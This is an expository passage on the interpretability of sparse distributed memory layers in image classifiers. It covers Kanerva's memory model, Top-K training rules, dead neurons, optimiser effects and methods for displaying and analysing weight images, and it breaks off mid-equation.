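# Interpretability of sparse memory layers and learned prototypes in image models

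## What a memory layer is, and why its weights can be viewed as images

A neural network that classifies images takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for every class. It computes the scores using one or more layers of neurons, simple units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and add up the products. Training changes the weights until the scores are mostly right. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights encode, which is usually hard because most weights in a large network connect one neuron to another and have no meaning a person could read from them. Weights that connect a neuron directly to pixels are an exception, because a person can view them as an image. In most networks these images look like static, but in some, particularly networks that work like a memory, they look like a frog or a handwritten 4.

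### One neuron and one image

The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a computer stores as a list of 784 numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_{784}$. A neuron with a connection to every pixel has 784 weights, $w_1, \dots, w_{784}$, and computes the dot product

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i .$$

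An activation function then determines how much of this number goes on to the next layer. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Weight number 300 belongs to pixel number 300, in row 11 and column 20, so we can plot it at that position. Plotting all 784 weights this way gives a 28 by 28 picture, the neuron's *weight image*. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) showed weight images for the hidden neurons of a digit classifier, with a colour scale for the size of each weight.

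Colour photographs need three weights per pixel. The standard collection here is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so each neuron has 3,072 weights. ImageNet32 is larger and more varied, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to the same size. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, reshapes the weights to 32 by 32 by 3. Because raw weights may be tiny or negative, he also rescales them to span the range from 0 to 255 that a screen can show. Brightness in a weight image is therefore relative, and a pattern of small weights can look as vivid as a pattern of large ones.

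Every neuron that receives pixels has a weight image, even an untrained one, whose image is random speckle. The image shows the neuron's weights, but we need an argument to conclude that it also shows what the neuron responds to.

### Why a large dot product means a match

A neuron that takes a two-by-two-pixel image as input might have weight 1 on both left-hand pixels and 0 on both right-hand ones. Its weight image is then a vertical stroke on the left. If the input is that same stroke, with ink counted as 1, the dot product is 2. A solid block of ink also gives 2, because the neuron adds up ink on the left and ignores ink on the right.

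Dividing every vector by its own length breaks the tie. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries: $\sqrt{2}$ for the stroke and for the weights, 2 for the block. After the division the stroke scores 1 and the block about 0.71. In general

$$w \cdot x = \|w\| \, \|x\| \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and with both lengths equal to 1 only $\cos\theta$ remains. This is the *cosine similarity*. It is 1 when image and weights coincide, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they are opposites. For vectors of unit length the squared distance $\|w-x\|^2$ equals $2 - 2\,w \cdot x$, so the neuron with the largest dot product is also the one whose weights lie nearest to the image. And among all possible images of unit length, the one that excites the neuron most is the weight image itself.

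Not every network meets these conditions. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) imposes them by scaling images and weights to unit length and removing the bias, a constant that an ordinary neuron adds to its dot product. Each activation is then a cosine similarity. Krotov and Hopfield only keep pixels and weights between −1 and 1, which makes the dot product a rougher measure of similarity.

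Even with exact cosine similarity, the input that would activate a neuron most strongly may not resemble anything in the training data. A neuron can be useful even if its weights are only modestly similar to many digits and close to none of them. Its weight image then looks like noise, even though it shows the weights accurately.

### The network as addresses and values

One neuron cannot classify digits, but a layer of them can. A network with one hidden layer turns an input $\xi$ into an output $y$ by

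$$y = X_v \, f(X_a^{T} \xi + b_a) + b_v .$$

Each column of $X_a$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of $X_v$ holds its outgoing weights. The activation function is $f$, and the biases are $b_a$ and $b_v$. Bricken and colleagues call the columns of $X_a$ addresses and those of $X_v$ values, treating the network as a kind of lookup. A neuron's *address weights* determine which inputs it responds to, and its *value weights* determine what it then adds to the output. For MNIST the output has ten entries, so each hidden neuron has ten value weights, which act as votes for or against each digit. When the network receives an image, the neurons whose addresses match it become active. The network adds up their votes in proportion to their activity and predicts the digit with the largest total. A layer that works this way is a *memory layer*.

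*Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) similarly interprets the weights of a dense associative memory, a relative of the network above: the input weights encode patterns, and the output weights measure how much each pattern counts towards a class. Its data were not images, so pixels are needed only to display the weights, not to interpret them this way.

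The formula fits any network with one hidden layer, so calling one a memory is informative only when few neurons respond to each input. This sparsity was the central idea of the model this vocabulary comes from.

### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva developed sparse distributed memory (SDM) in the 1980s as a mathematical model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) compares it with ordinary computer memory. A computer memory with about a million locations uses 20-bit addresses, and every possible address has its own location. SDM uses much longer addresses, for example 1,000 bits. It would be impossible to build a location for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible addresses, so SDM has only a million "hard locations", whose addresses are picked at random. An incoming address activates every hard location within a certain Hamming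 distance (the number of bits in which two addresses differ), because it almost never matches one exactly.

In Kanerva's sample memory, the limit is 447 differing bits out of 1,000, which activates about 445 of the million locations on average. An active location therefore matches the input address on at least 553 bits, compared with about 500 for a random location. With bits written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, 553 matches give a cosine similarity of only 0.106, so an active location in SDM need not look much like the input.

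Each location holds a row of counters, all starting at zero. To write a word, the memory activates the locations near the word's address. In each one, it raises the counter for every 1-bit of the word and lowers the counter for every 0-bit. To read, it activates the locations near the query, adds up their counters position by position, and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive.

Bricken and colleagues use a continuous version, in which all addresses have unit length and "near" means a cosine similarity of at least $c$. Let the columns of $P_a$ be the addresses of the patterns to be stored and the columns of $P_v$ the values to be written there. Writing and reading are then

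$$X_v = P_v \, b(P_a^{T} X_a), \qquad y = X_v \, b(X_a^{T} \xi),$$

where $b$ turns every similarity of at least $c$ into 1 and every smaller one into 0. In words, each neuron's value vector is the sum of the values of all patterns that fall near it, and the output is the sum of the value vectors of all neurons near the query. The second equation is the network of the previous section with $b$ as its activation function and without the biases.

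Suppose the memory stores three patterns, images of a 4, a 9 and a 7, and that the value of each is its class label. Their neighbourhoods overlap, so some neurons store one label and others store a sum of two or three. A query image of a messy 4 activates four neurons. Two of them store only the label 4, one stores 4 and 9, and one stores all three. Their sum contains the label 4 four times, 9 twice and 7 once, so the memory outputs 4. This doesn't require any neuron to store the label 4 alone, because the pattern nearest to the query shares the most neurons with it.

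The same counting works for larger memories. With 10,000 random words stored in Kanerva's sample memory, a query at a stored address returns about 445 copies of the right bit and about 2,000 bits from other words, which mostly cancel. His variance formula gives a typical error of about 53 for the sum, which is small enough compared with 445 that the right bit is clear.

### Why random addresses show nothing

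In SDM, Kanerva draws the address matrix at random before any data arrive and never changes it. Storing data changes only the counters. Displayed as an image, the address of a hard location is therefore random binary noise, and it would look the same whether the memory stored digits or recorded speech.

The memory stores what it learns in its values. Kanerva shows this with a picture of a circle on a 16 by 16 grid. He stored nine copies, each with 20% noise and each at its own address, then used a tenth noisy copy as the query. The memory returned a fairly clean circle, and using that circle as the next query returned a nearly perfect one. He had never stored a noise-free circle, so the memory built the clean one by averaging the noisy copies, while the addresses remained random bits.

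Fixed random addresses also work badly on real data. Images, sounds and texts occupy small regions of the space of possible inputs. Kanerva notes that when such data go into a memory with uniformly scattered addresses, many locations never become active, and many of the rest become active so often that their contents turn into noise. Wu, Wayne and colleagues (2018) also say in *The Kanerva Machine* that the assumption of uniformly distributed inputs in Kanerva's model rarely holds in practice.

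The obvious remedy is to put the addresses where the data are. Kanerva describes several attempts to do this. Joglekar (1989), working on the pronunciation of English text, got his best results by using some of the data addresses as hard addresses. Danforth (1990) replaced random addresses with ones that represented spoken words, which greatly improved the recognition of spoken digits.

Moving the addresses creates a problem, because a fixed similarity threshold activates a steady number of neurons only if the addresses are spread evenly. Keeler (1988) proposed varying the threshold so that the same number of neurons responds to every input. *Top-K activation* does this by keeping the $k$ most excited neurons of a layer active and silencing the others. Bricken and colleagues combine it with learned addresses in a network they call the SDMLP, usually with $k = 10$ in a layer of 1,000 or 10,000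 neurons.

A memory layer's weights form an image worth interpreting only if its addresses are learned and its input is made of pixels. Wu and colleagues also train the addresses of their memory and scale them to unit length, but each address has 50 entries, and the network compares it with a code computed from the image rather than with the pixels. Those addresses contain information about the data but can't be displayed as images.

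### Feature, part, prototype, exemplar

Learned address weights could take several forms. Krotov and Hopfield contrast two theories of recognition. In feature matching, the network breaks an input into features, any of which may occur in several kinds of object. In prototype theory, it recognises an object as a whole by comparing it with a blurred, abstract version of its kind. Sorting weight images requires two more terms besides "feature" and "prototype".

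A *feature* is a weight pattern that helps to recognise several classes and need not resemble any object. For example, a patch of negative weights at the lower left of the digit, with faint speckle elsewhere, would not look like a digit. It would count in favour of 4 and 9, which usually have no ink there, and against 6 and 8, which do.

A *part* is a piece of an object that combines with other pieces to form the whole. For example, an upright pen stroke can be the stem of a 4 or a 9, or nearly all of a 1. Like features, parts recur across classes, but a person can say what a part depicts.

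A *prototype* resembles a whole member of one class and is usually a blend of several training images. For example, a prototype of a 4 might have soft edges and a crossbar that is smeared because writers put it at different heights.

An *exemplar* is close to a copy of one training image. For example, it would show one writer's 4, including the kink in the crossbar.

Prototypes and exemplars differ only by degree. A weight image that shows a sharp 4 may be a copy of one training image or the average of twenty very similar ones, and the only way to find out is to compare it with the training set.

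A class may also have many prototypes. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) describes a memory that learned digits without labels and then let each of 1,000 inputs settle into a stable pattern, which the paper calls a prototype. Each class had more than one prototype, and some prototypes attracted members of the wrong class. For example, a 9 with an open loop settled into a 4. These prototypes are different from a neuron's address weights, which are also called prototypes.

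A memory also does not have to contain whole objects. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) reports a network with 50 hidden neurons that stored all 60,000 MNIST training digits, and displays its learned weights as images. With 1,200 times as many digits as neurons, the network cannot dedicate a neuron to each image.

### The question

Joglekar's shortcut, applied to MNIST, would give every neuron a flawless digit as its weight image. These images would be exemplars, but they would not be evidence about learning, because the designer put them there. In a network trained by gradient descent, the weights start as random numbers and change in whatever direction reduces the error, and a low error does not require them to look like anything. If a 4 nevertheless appears in the weights, something in the training rule or the architecture favoured it.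 Even then, the network may not rely on that 4 in the way a person would suppose. Which learning rules turn address weights into recognisable pictures, and what can we conclude from such a picture?

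## How a sparse distributed memory layer learns from pixels

Bricken and colleagues designed the SDMLP to reduce catastrophic forgetting, a problem that isn't specific to images. A network that learns several tasks in a row tends to lose the earlier ones, because training on each new task overwrites weights that the earlier tasks relied on. *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory* (2025) describes SDM-based networks that use Top-K activation to reduce this forgetting. If only ten neurons respond to an image, only about ten have to change when the network learns from it.

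The same restriction affects the weights, because a neuron learns only from images that activate it. A neuron that responds to a few similar images therefore ends up with very different weights from one that responds to every image.

### One training step

Let $w_i$ be the address weights of neuron $i$, and let $v_{ic}$ be its value weight for class $c$. The image $x$ and the address weights have length 1 and there is no bias, so each activation $a_i = w_i \cdot x$ is the cosine similarity between $w_i$ and $x$.

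These constraints prevent a neuron from outcompeting the others just because its weights are larger. Without them, a neuron whose weights have length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the image would score 1.2 and beat a perfect match of length 1, which would score 1. Bricken and colleagues found that when they removed the constraints, a few "greedy" neurons took over and kept changing with every new task. A greedy neuron learns from images of many classes, so its weights mix all of them.

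Next, the layer subtracts the $(k+1)$-th largest activation, $I$, from every neuron and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_i^* = \max(0,\; a_i - I).$$

This leaves at most $k$ neurons active. For each class, the network sums their value weights, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, $y_c = \sum_i a_i^* v_{ic}$, and softmax turns these totals into probabilities $p_c$. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class has a high probability.

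Gradient descent then changes the value weights by

$$v_{ic} \leftarrow v_{ic} + \eta\, a_i^* (t_c - p_c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It changes the address weights at the same time, by a rule derived further below. Finally, the network sets all negative weights to zero and rescales each neuron's address weights to length 1. The value weights are therefore never negative either, so a neuron can vote for a class strongly, weakly or not at all, but never against it.

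Kanerva's memory adds the label to every active location, whereas the SDMLP adds the difference between the label and the prediction, so it stops writing once the prediction is right. Bricken and colleagues argue that learned addresses need this kind of correction. When a neuron's address moves, different images activate it, and the labels it stored earlier may no longer fit them.

### Subtraction and masking

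Other Top-K networks, such as the one by Makhzani and Frey (2014), use masking, which keeps the $k$ largest activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If four neurons have activations 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and $k$ is 2, masking gives 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. Subtraction gives 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the best match has three times as much influence on the output as the second-best.

If neuron $j$ is the runner-up for an image, a winning neuron $i$ passes on $(w_i - w_j) \cdot x$, which measures how much better it matches the image than neuron $j$ does. Two neurons with nearly identical pictures of a frog can both win for the same frog but contribute very little if a third neuron with a similar picture is a close runner-up.

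Bricken and colleagues found that masking gave higher accuracy when the network trained on a single large dataset, and that subtraction preserved earlier tasks better. They attribute the second result to subtraction working like a learning rate that adapts to how densely neurons cover a region. Where many neurons lie close to an image, the runner-up is almost as active as the winners, so subtracting its activity leaves theirs close to zero, whereas the remaining activity stays large where there are few neurons. The equations directly support this interpretation for the value weights, whose update contains the factor $a_i^*$. The update of the address weights does not contain it, so any effect on the weight images must be indirect, through the votes and the predictions.

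### Dead neurons

Because the address weights are random at the start of training, a few neurons happen to lie closer to the data than the others, and Top-K activates those few for every image. The rest, called *dead neurons*, are never active, so they receive no gradient and their weights don't change. In one comparison, 55% of the neurons were dead in a Top-K network without the other SDM rules, and 18% in an SDMLP without unit-length weights.

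One solution is to place the neurons near the data before training, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the data vary. This has the same drawback for interpretability as Joglekar's shortcut, because the weights would contain information about the images before the network had learned anything. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) instead ranked neurons higher in the competition the longer they had been inactive.

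The SDMLP starts without any competition. All neurons are active at first, and the network lowers $k$ a little in every epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

$$k_t = \max\!\left(k_{\text{target}},\ \left\lfloor k_{\max} - \frac{E_t\,(k_{\max}-k_{\text{target}})}{s} \right\rfloor\right).$$

Here $E_t$ is the current epoch and $s$ is the number of epochs the reduction takes. With 1,000 neurons, a target of 10 and $s = 100$, the layer keeps 505 neurons active at epoch 50 and 10 from epoch 100 onwards. Every neuron can therefore move towards the data before competition becomes severe.

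Lowering $k$ slowly works because pixels and weights are non-negative. Their dot product can't be negative, so at the start every neuron responds to and learns from almost every image. If weights can be negative, many neurons start with negative activations, which the activation function sets to zero, and lowering $k$ slowly doesn't help them.

For that case, Bricken and colleagues adapted a mechanism from brain development that Gozel and Gerstner (2021) had modelled. The neurotransmitter GABA excites young neurons and inhibits mature ones. In their network, each neuron has a factor $\lambda_i$ that rises from −1 to 1 as the neuron accumulates activations, and the layer computes $\max(0, a_i - \lambda_i I)$. This adds $I$ to the activation of a new neuron, while a mature neuron stays active only if its activation exceeds $I$, the activation of the runner-up. For training on CIFAR-10 pixels,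 they set the switch from excitation to inhibition to take 5 million activations, or 100 epochs for a neuron that responds to all 50,000 images. They did not look for the shortest period that would work. For embeddings, the vectors that a trained network computes from images, 250,000 activations were enough.

Neurons can still die if the learning rate is too low, because the competition then starts before they have reached the data. In experiments on pixels, the number of dead neurons jumped just after the switch and then levelled off, which is consistent with this explanation. The non-negativity rule can also kill a neuron if its weights all fall to zero, because it then can't respond to anything.

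A dead neuron, which no image activates any more, still has a weight image. This is random speckle if the neuron died at the start, but may still be a recognisable blend of training images if it died after $k$ was gradually reduced.

### Stale momentum

With the switch in place, Bricken and colleagues found that some training runs kept losing neurons long after the competition had begun. The cause was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only the current gradient $g_t$, multiplied by the learning rate. Most other optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, which help when every weight receives a new gradient at every step.

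In a sparse layer with 10,000 neurons, $k = 10$ active neurons per image and batches of 128 images, one batch produces at most 1,280 activations, so at least 87% of the neurons receive no gradient. SGD with momentum can still move their weights, because it updates each weight by a velocity, typically 0.9 times the previous velocity plus the new gradient. Ten batches after a neuron becomes inactive, its velocity is still 35% of its former size. If the neuron stays inactive, its weights drift a further nine times the distance of their last step, in a direction determined by images it no longer responds to.

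RMSProp and Adam, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, have a second problem. RMSProp divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients:

$$u_t = 0.99\,u_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t^2, \qquad \text{step} \propto \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{u_t}} .$$

During a long inactive period, $u_t$, the running average of squared gradients, falls almost to zero. When a new gradient arrives, $u_t$ rises to only about 1% of its square, so RMSProp's step is about $g_t / (0.1\,|g_t|)$, which has size 10 however small the gradient is. For a neuron with a steady gradient, the step size would be about 1. Adam also averages the gradient itself, so its step after a long pause is about 1 with the settings in the paper. In a toy model of this effect in the published code of Bricken, Davies and colleagues, RMSProp amplified gradients of 0.2 about 50 times and Adam about 5 times.

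A sudden large step can move a neuron away from the images for which it ranked in the top $k$. If it then ranks in the top $k$ for no image, it never learns again. Bricken and colleagues think these jumps do more damage than the drift. RMSProp is good evidence for that because it kills many neurons even though it doesn't move inactive ones. In their runs on CIFAR-10 pixels, Adam and RMSProp kept killing neurons after Top-K had taken full effect. Plain SGD avoids both the jumps and the drift because it keeps no averages, but its learning rate needs more careful tuning. For pretraining they recommend SGD with momentum, which killed no additional neurons on CIFAR-10 pixels at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.09.

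They also changed one rule at a time to test how much each matters. The networks had 1,000 neurons and $k = 10$, and learned CIFAR-10 as five successive tasks of two classes each.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on all ten classes after the last task |
|---|---|
| SDMLP trained with plain SGD | 0.63 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.57 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.54 |
| Masking instead of subtraction | 0.38 |
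| No gradual reduction of $k$ | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.23 |
| RMSProp | 0.20 |
| No unit-length constraint | 0.20 |
| Bias in the hidden layer | 0.20 |
| Bias in the output layer | 0.20 |

A network that remembered only the two classes of the last task would score 0.20, so the bottom rows amount to complete forgetting. The output bias causes forgetting differently from the others, because the network learns a large bias for the current classes and then predicts them for every input. These experiments measured forgetting on embeddings, so they don't show which rules a layer needs for its weights to look like pictures. To find those rules, we can work out what the update does to the address weights.

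### Weights as sums of training images

Consider a neuron that is active for an image $x$ whose correct class is $\ell$. If we treat the subtracted term $I$ as a constant, the chain rule gives the update

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\alpha_i\,x, \qquad \alpha_i = v_{i\ell} - \sum_c p_c\,v_{ic}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of the whole image to the neuron's weights. The sign of $\alpha_i$ depends on how the neuron's vote for the correct class compares with its average vote across all classes, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns to them.

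Suppose a neuron has a value weight of 3 for frogs and 1 for trucks, and the network gives an image a 60% probability of being a frog and 40% of being a truck. The average vote is then 2.2. If the image is a frog, the coefficient is 0.8 and the weights move towards it, while for a truck the coefficient is −1.2 and they move away. If the network gives a frog image a 99% probability of being a frog, the coefficient drops to 0.02, so images that the network classifies correctly and confidently have almost no effect.

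If a neuron votes only for frogs, training adds each frog image to the neuron's address in proportion to one minus the probability the network assigned to the frog class. It subtracts every other image in proportion to the probability assigned to that class. Frog images that activate the neuron also change its value weights, raising its vote for frogs, and a higher vote pulls its address further towards frog images. The neuron's random initial votes may therefore determine which class it ends up voting for.

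Rescaling to length 1 doesn't break the sum. As long as no weight reaches zero and needs clipping, the weights after many steps point in the direction of

$$w_i^{(0)} + \sum_{t} \beta_t\, x_t ,$$

where $w_i^{(0)}$ is the initial noise and the sum runs over the images for which the neuron was active. Each $\beta_t$ is $\eta\alpha_i$ multiplied by all the lengths by which the network has divided the weights so far. Positive steps make the vector longer before each division, so when they dominate, later images count for more and the share of the initial noise shrinks.

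By almost the same derivation, the first-layer weights of an ordinary ReLU network trained with SGD are also a sum of training images plus initial noise. Bricken and colleagues found that almost every input activated every neuron in their ReLU networks, so each neuron adds and subtracts images from the whole training set. Most of what the images have in common cancels out, leaving a contrast between classes on top of noise that nothing forces to shrink. In contrast, Top-K limits the sum to images for which the neuron was among the best matches, and these tend to resemble each other.

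Adam breaks the derivation in another place. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so the change to the weights is no longer a multiple of the image. In Adam's first step on an image with pixels 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, the first two weights change by the same amount, even though the first pixel is brighter. An Adam-trained layer can still learn patterns from the data, but we can't describe its weights as literally a blend of photographs.

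The treatment of $I$ matters too, since $I$ is itself the activation of a neuron, the runner-up. If the gradient passes through the subtraction, the runner-up also changes:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta \Big(\sum_{i\ \text{active}} \alpha_i\Big)\, x .$$

PyTorch, the software library used here, passes gradients through a sorted value unless the programmer blocks them. If they aren't blocked, the runner-up moves away from an image when the winners move towards it, and with ten winners its step may be ten times as large as theirs. Each neuron's weights would then contain positive images from its wins and negative images from the times it was runner-up, which would sharpen the differences between neighbours. Bricken and colleagues don't specify which version they trained, but they write that Top-K prevents more than $k$ neurons from updating for any input, which fits the blocked version. Both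 versions build the address weights out of training images.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose images have four pixels and class A consists of two images, $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. Both have length 1. A neuron starts with the speckle $(0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5)$, also of length 1, and wins only for images of class A. Over the whole of training, the coefficients add up to 5 for each image. The sum is

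$$(0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5) + 5\,(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) = (7.1, 7.7, 0.5, 0.5).$$

Rescaled to length 1, this is about $(0.68, 0.73, 0.05, 0.05)$. The neuron is now a blend of the two images with a trace of the speckle. With more steps it would approach $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, whose cosine similarity to each image is 0.99. The neuron is a prototype in the sense used in the previous section.

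If the neuron also fires for an image of class B, $(0, 0, 0.8, 0.6)$, with coefficients that add up to −5, the sum becomes $(7.1, 7.7, -3.5, -2.5)$, or $(0.63, 0.68, -0.31, -0.22)$ after rescaling. The result is a signed contrast in which light in the first two pixels counts for A and light in the last two counts against it. With 3,072 dimensions and dozens of classes and signs, it would be hard to recognise any object.

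If the network sets negative weights to zero before rescaling, the same neuron ends up with weights of about $(0.68, 0.73, 0, 0)$. These weights form a cleaner picture of A than those of the neuron that received no inputs from class B, because clipping also removes the speckle from the last two pixels. Non-negativity alone can therefore make a contrast look like an image.

Clipping also changes what the neuron computes. Neither version responds to the pure image of B, but an evenly lit image, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, activates the signed neuron at 0.39 and the clipped one at 0.71. Light in the last two pixels counts as evidence against A in the signed neuron but has no effect on the clipped one.

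When the classes share pixels, the weights are no longer a clean average of one class. If the image of class B is $(0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)$ instead, the sum is $(7.1, 3.7, -2.5, 0.5)$, and clipping and rescaling give about $(0.89, 0.46, 0, 0.06)$. The neuron still resembles class A but exaggerates the first pixel, which distinguishes A from B because only A uses it. Photographs of frogs and horses have light in almost every pixel, so we should expect the weights of an SDMLP to look more like this than like a clean average. Clipping had not removed most of the weights in two networks that Bricken and colleagues checked, one trained on pixels and one on embeddings. Only about 20% of the weights were below 0.01, which is a lenient limit for pixels because entries in a unit-length vector of 3,072 numbers have a typical size of 0.018.

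Bricken and colleagues compare the SDMLP's weight images only with those of a ReLU network, which lacks several of the SDMLP's rules at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of clipping from that of Top-K. A useful control would be an SDMLP trained on pixels with Top-K but without clipping, so that weights could be negative, using the GABA switch to prevent dead neurons. If its weights still resembled objects, clipping would not be the main cause of the resemblance.

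### Comparison with spherical k-means

A much simpler method, spherical k-means, would also find the blend in the first part of the example. It groups unit-length vectors without labels. It starts with a chosen number of unit-length centres, assigns every data vector to the centre with the highest cosine similarity, replaces each centre with the rescaled sum of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With two centres and the images above, it would normally end with one centre at $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$ for class A and one at the image of B.

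Another version processes one image at a time. It finds the nearest centre, adds a small multiple of the image to it and rescales the centre to length 1. An SDMLP with $k = 1$ would make the same change to its address weights if $\alpha_i$ were a positive constant. So a layer can learn weights that look like images without using any labels, just by averaging vectors that lie close together.

The labels change the result because the SDMLP gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify, whereas k-means gives every member of a group equal weight. K-means puts a frog and a cat that look almost the same in one group, but the SDMLP moves a neuron that raises the score for frogs away from the cat. In this respect it is closer to learning vector quantisation, which moves the nearest prototype towards an image with the same label and away from one with a different label. The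 SDMLP's groups also overlap, because each image contributes to ten neurons when $k = 10$.

K-means and the SDMLP also differ in what happens to their initial noise. K-means recalculates each centre from its members, so the starting values are gone after one round, unless a centre has no members (the k-means counterpart of a dead neuron). Training the SDMLP only dilutes its initial noise. As the errors approach zero, so do the coefficients, and any remaining speckle stays in the weights.

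### Manifold tiling

None of this guarantees that the neurons will spread out. A thousand neurons could all move to the same region where many images lie, each with a similar picture. The *data manifold* is the small region of input space that real images occupy. In *manifold tiling*, neurons spread over the manifold so that each one covers a small neighbourhood.

Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018) give a mathematical reason for tiling in *Manifold-tiling localized receptive fields are optimal in similarity-preserving neural networks*. They study networks of neurons with non-negative activity, optimised so that similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity and dissimilar inputs produce patterns with little overlap. They prove that for data on symmetric manifolds, such as a circle, the best solution consists of neurons that each respond to a limited neighbourhood. In simulations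 on standard datasets, the networks also developed such neurons.

The responses are local because activity cannot be negative. Two patterns of non-negative activity have zero overlap only if no neuron is active in both, so a neuron that responds to one point must be silent for points that are sufficiently different. Covering the whole circle therefore takes several neurons, each active over one arc. If activity could be negative, two neurons would be enough, one encoding the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Both would respond all the way around the circle, and points a quarter-circle apart would still have zero overlap because positive and negative products would cancel.

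The SDMLP meets some of these conditions. Its activity is non-negative, and Top-K keeps most neurons inactive for any given image. However, it is trained only to classify images correctly and has no similarity objective, so the proof makes tiling plausible but doesn't establish it. Bricken and colleagues found that some neurons in their trained network were active far more often than others, so the neurons didn't cover the manifold in proportion to the density of the data. They suggest the classification objective may be the reason.

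We can estimate how many images a typical neuron blends. Each image activates up to $k$ neurons, so with $m$ training images and $r$ neurons, the average neuron is active for about $mk/r$ images. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 10$, that is 500 images in a layer of 1,000 neurons and 50 in a layer of 10,000. With 10,000 neurons and $k = 1$, it is five, few enough that a prototype could be mistaken for an exemplar.

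## Methods for inspecting the weights

Researchers can't tell from a weight image alone whether it shows a prototype or an exemplar, so they also compare the weights with the training set, measure which classes a neuron responds to, and test whether people can predict its behaviour. Each method involves choices that can make a neuron look more specialised, or more like an object, than it is.

### Reshaping and rescaling

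Reshaped weights need rescaling before display, because at unit length they are so small that a screen expecting values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) would show an almost black square. Bricken and colleagues subtract the smallest weight from all the others and divide by the largest result:

$$w'_i = \frac{w_i - \min_j w_j}{\max_j w_j - \min_j w_j} .$$

Rescaling each neuron's weights separately to the range 0 to 1 makes its smallest weight black and its largest white, whatever their actual values. Suppose one neuron has the weights −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and another has 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so their weight images are identical. But light in the first pixel lowers the activation of the first neuron and slightly raises that of the second, and the first neuron's weights span a range 30 times as wide. Scaling each weight vector to unit length first doesn't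 solve the problem, because if the vector is almost uniform, the rescaling still stretches its tiny differences to full contrast.

Zero also has a different brightness in each picture. It is black for a neuron whose smallest weight is zero, and mid-grey for a neuron whose weights are evenly spread around zero. A ReLU network with negative weights therefore tends to look greyer than an SDMLP, regardless of what either has learned.

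Krotov and Hopfield use a colour scale centred on zero, so a viewer can see the sign of each weight. In some of their networks, white margins surround the strokes of a digit. White marks a weight near zero, so ink in that pixel hardly affects the neuron. Krotov and Hopfield attribute the margins to the varying thickness of the strokes in the training images. Min-max rescaling would turn the margins grey, and a viewer couldn't distinguish them from weak positive weights. For colour photographs, the three colour channels already use up the colours of the screen, so a signed scale would require separate pictures for the red, green and blue weights, and an animal would be harder to recognise in them.

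Outliers are a problem for both scales. If one weight is 0.5 and all the others lie between 0 and 0.05, the others share the darkest tenth of the range and any pattern in them is nearly invisible. Clipping the largest weights before display makes the pattern visible but hides the outlier, which may matter more to the neuron's output than any other weight shown.

### The images that activate a neuron most

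We can also run every training image through the layer and look at the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. If images and weights have unit length, these are the images closest to the neuron's weights. Bricken and colleagues looked at the top three images for a neuron whose weights resemble a frog.

In a Top-K layer, ranking images by a neuron's activation can give different results before and after the competition. An image may be very similar to the neuron's weights but even more similar to those of ten other neurons, so the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Ranking by $a_i^*$, the activation that remains after the subtraction, excludes such images.

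Because pixel values can't be negative, cosine similarities between images are high even when the images have nothing in common. Two unrelated images of static, with each pixel's brightness chosen at random between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A similarity of 0.8 between a neuron's weights and a photograph of a frog is therefore weak evidence of a match. To better judge the match, we can compare this similarity with the neuron's similarity to random photographs, or subtract the average image from both the weights and the photographs before computing similarities.

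The top of the list also shows only a small part of what a neuron responds to. In an SDMLP with 1,000 neurons and $k = 10$, the average neuron is active for 500 CIFAR-10 images, so the top three are 0.6% of them. If those three are all frogs, the other 497 might be frogs too, or they might just share a brown blob on a green background. Showing every fiftieth image in the ranking would be a simple way to check.

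### Decomposing weights into training images

Gradient descent builds address weights by adding and subtracting training images, and we can try to run this calculation backwards. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, did this for dense associative memories trained on MNIST. Let the columns of $X$ be the training images and let $\alpha$ be the list of their unknown contributions to a neuron's weights $w$. Then

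$$w = X\alpha, \qquad \alpha = X^{+} w,$$

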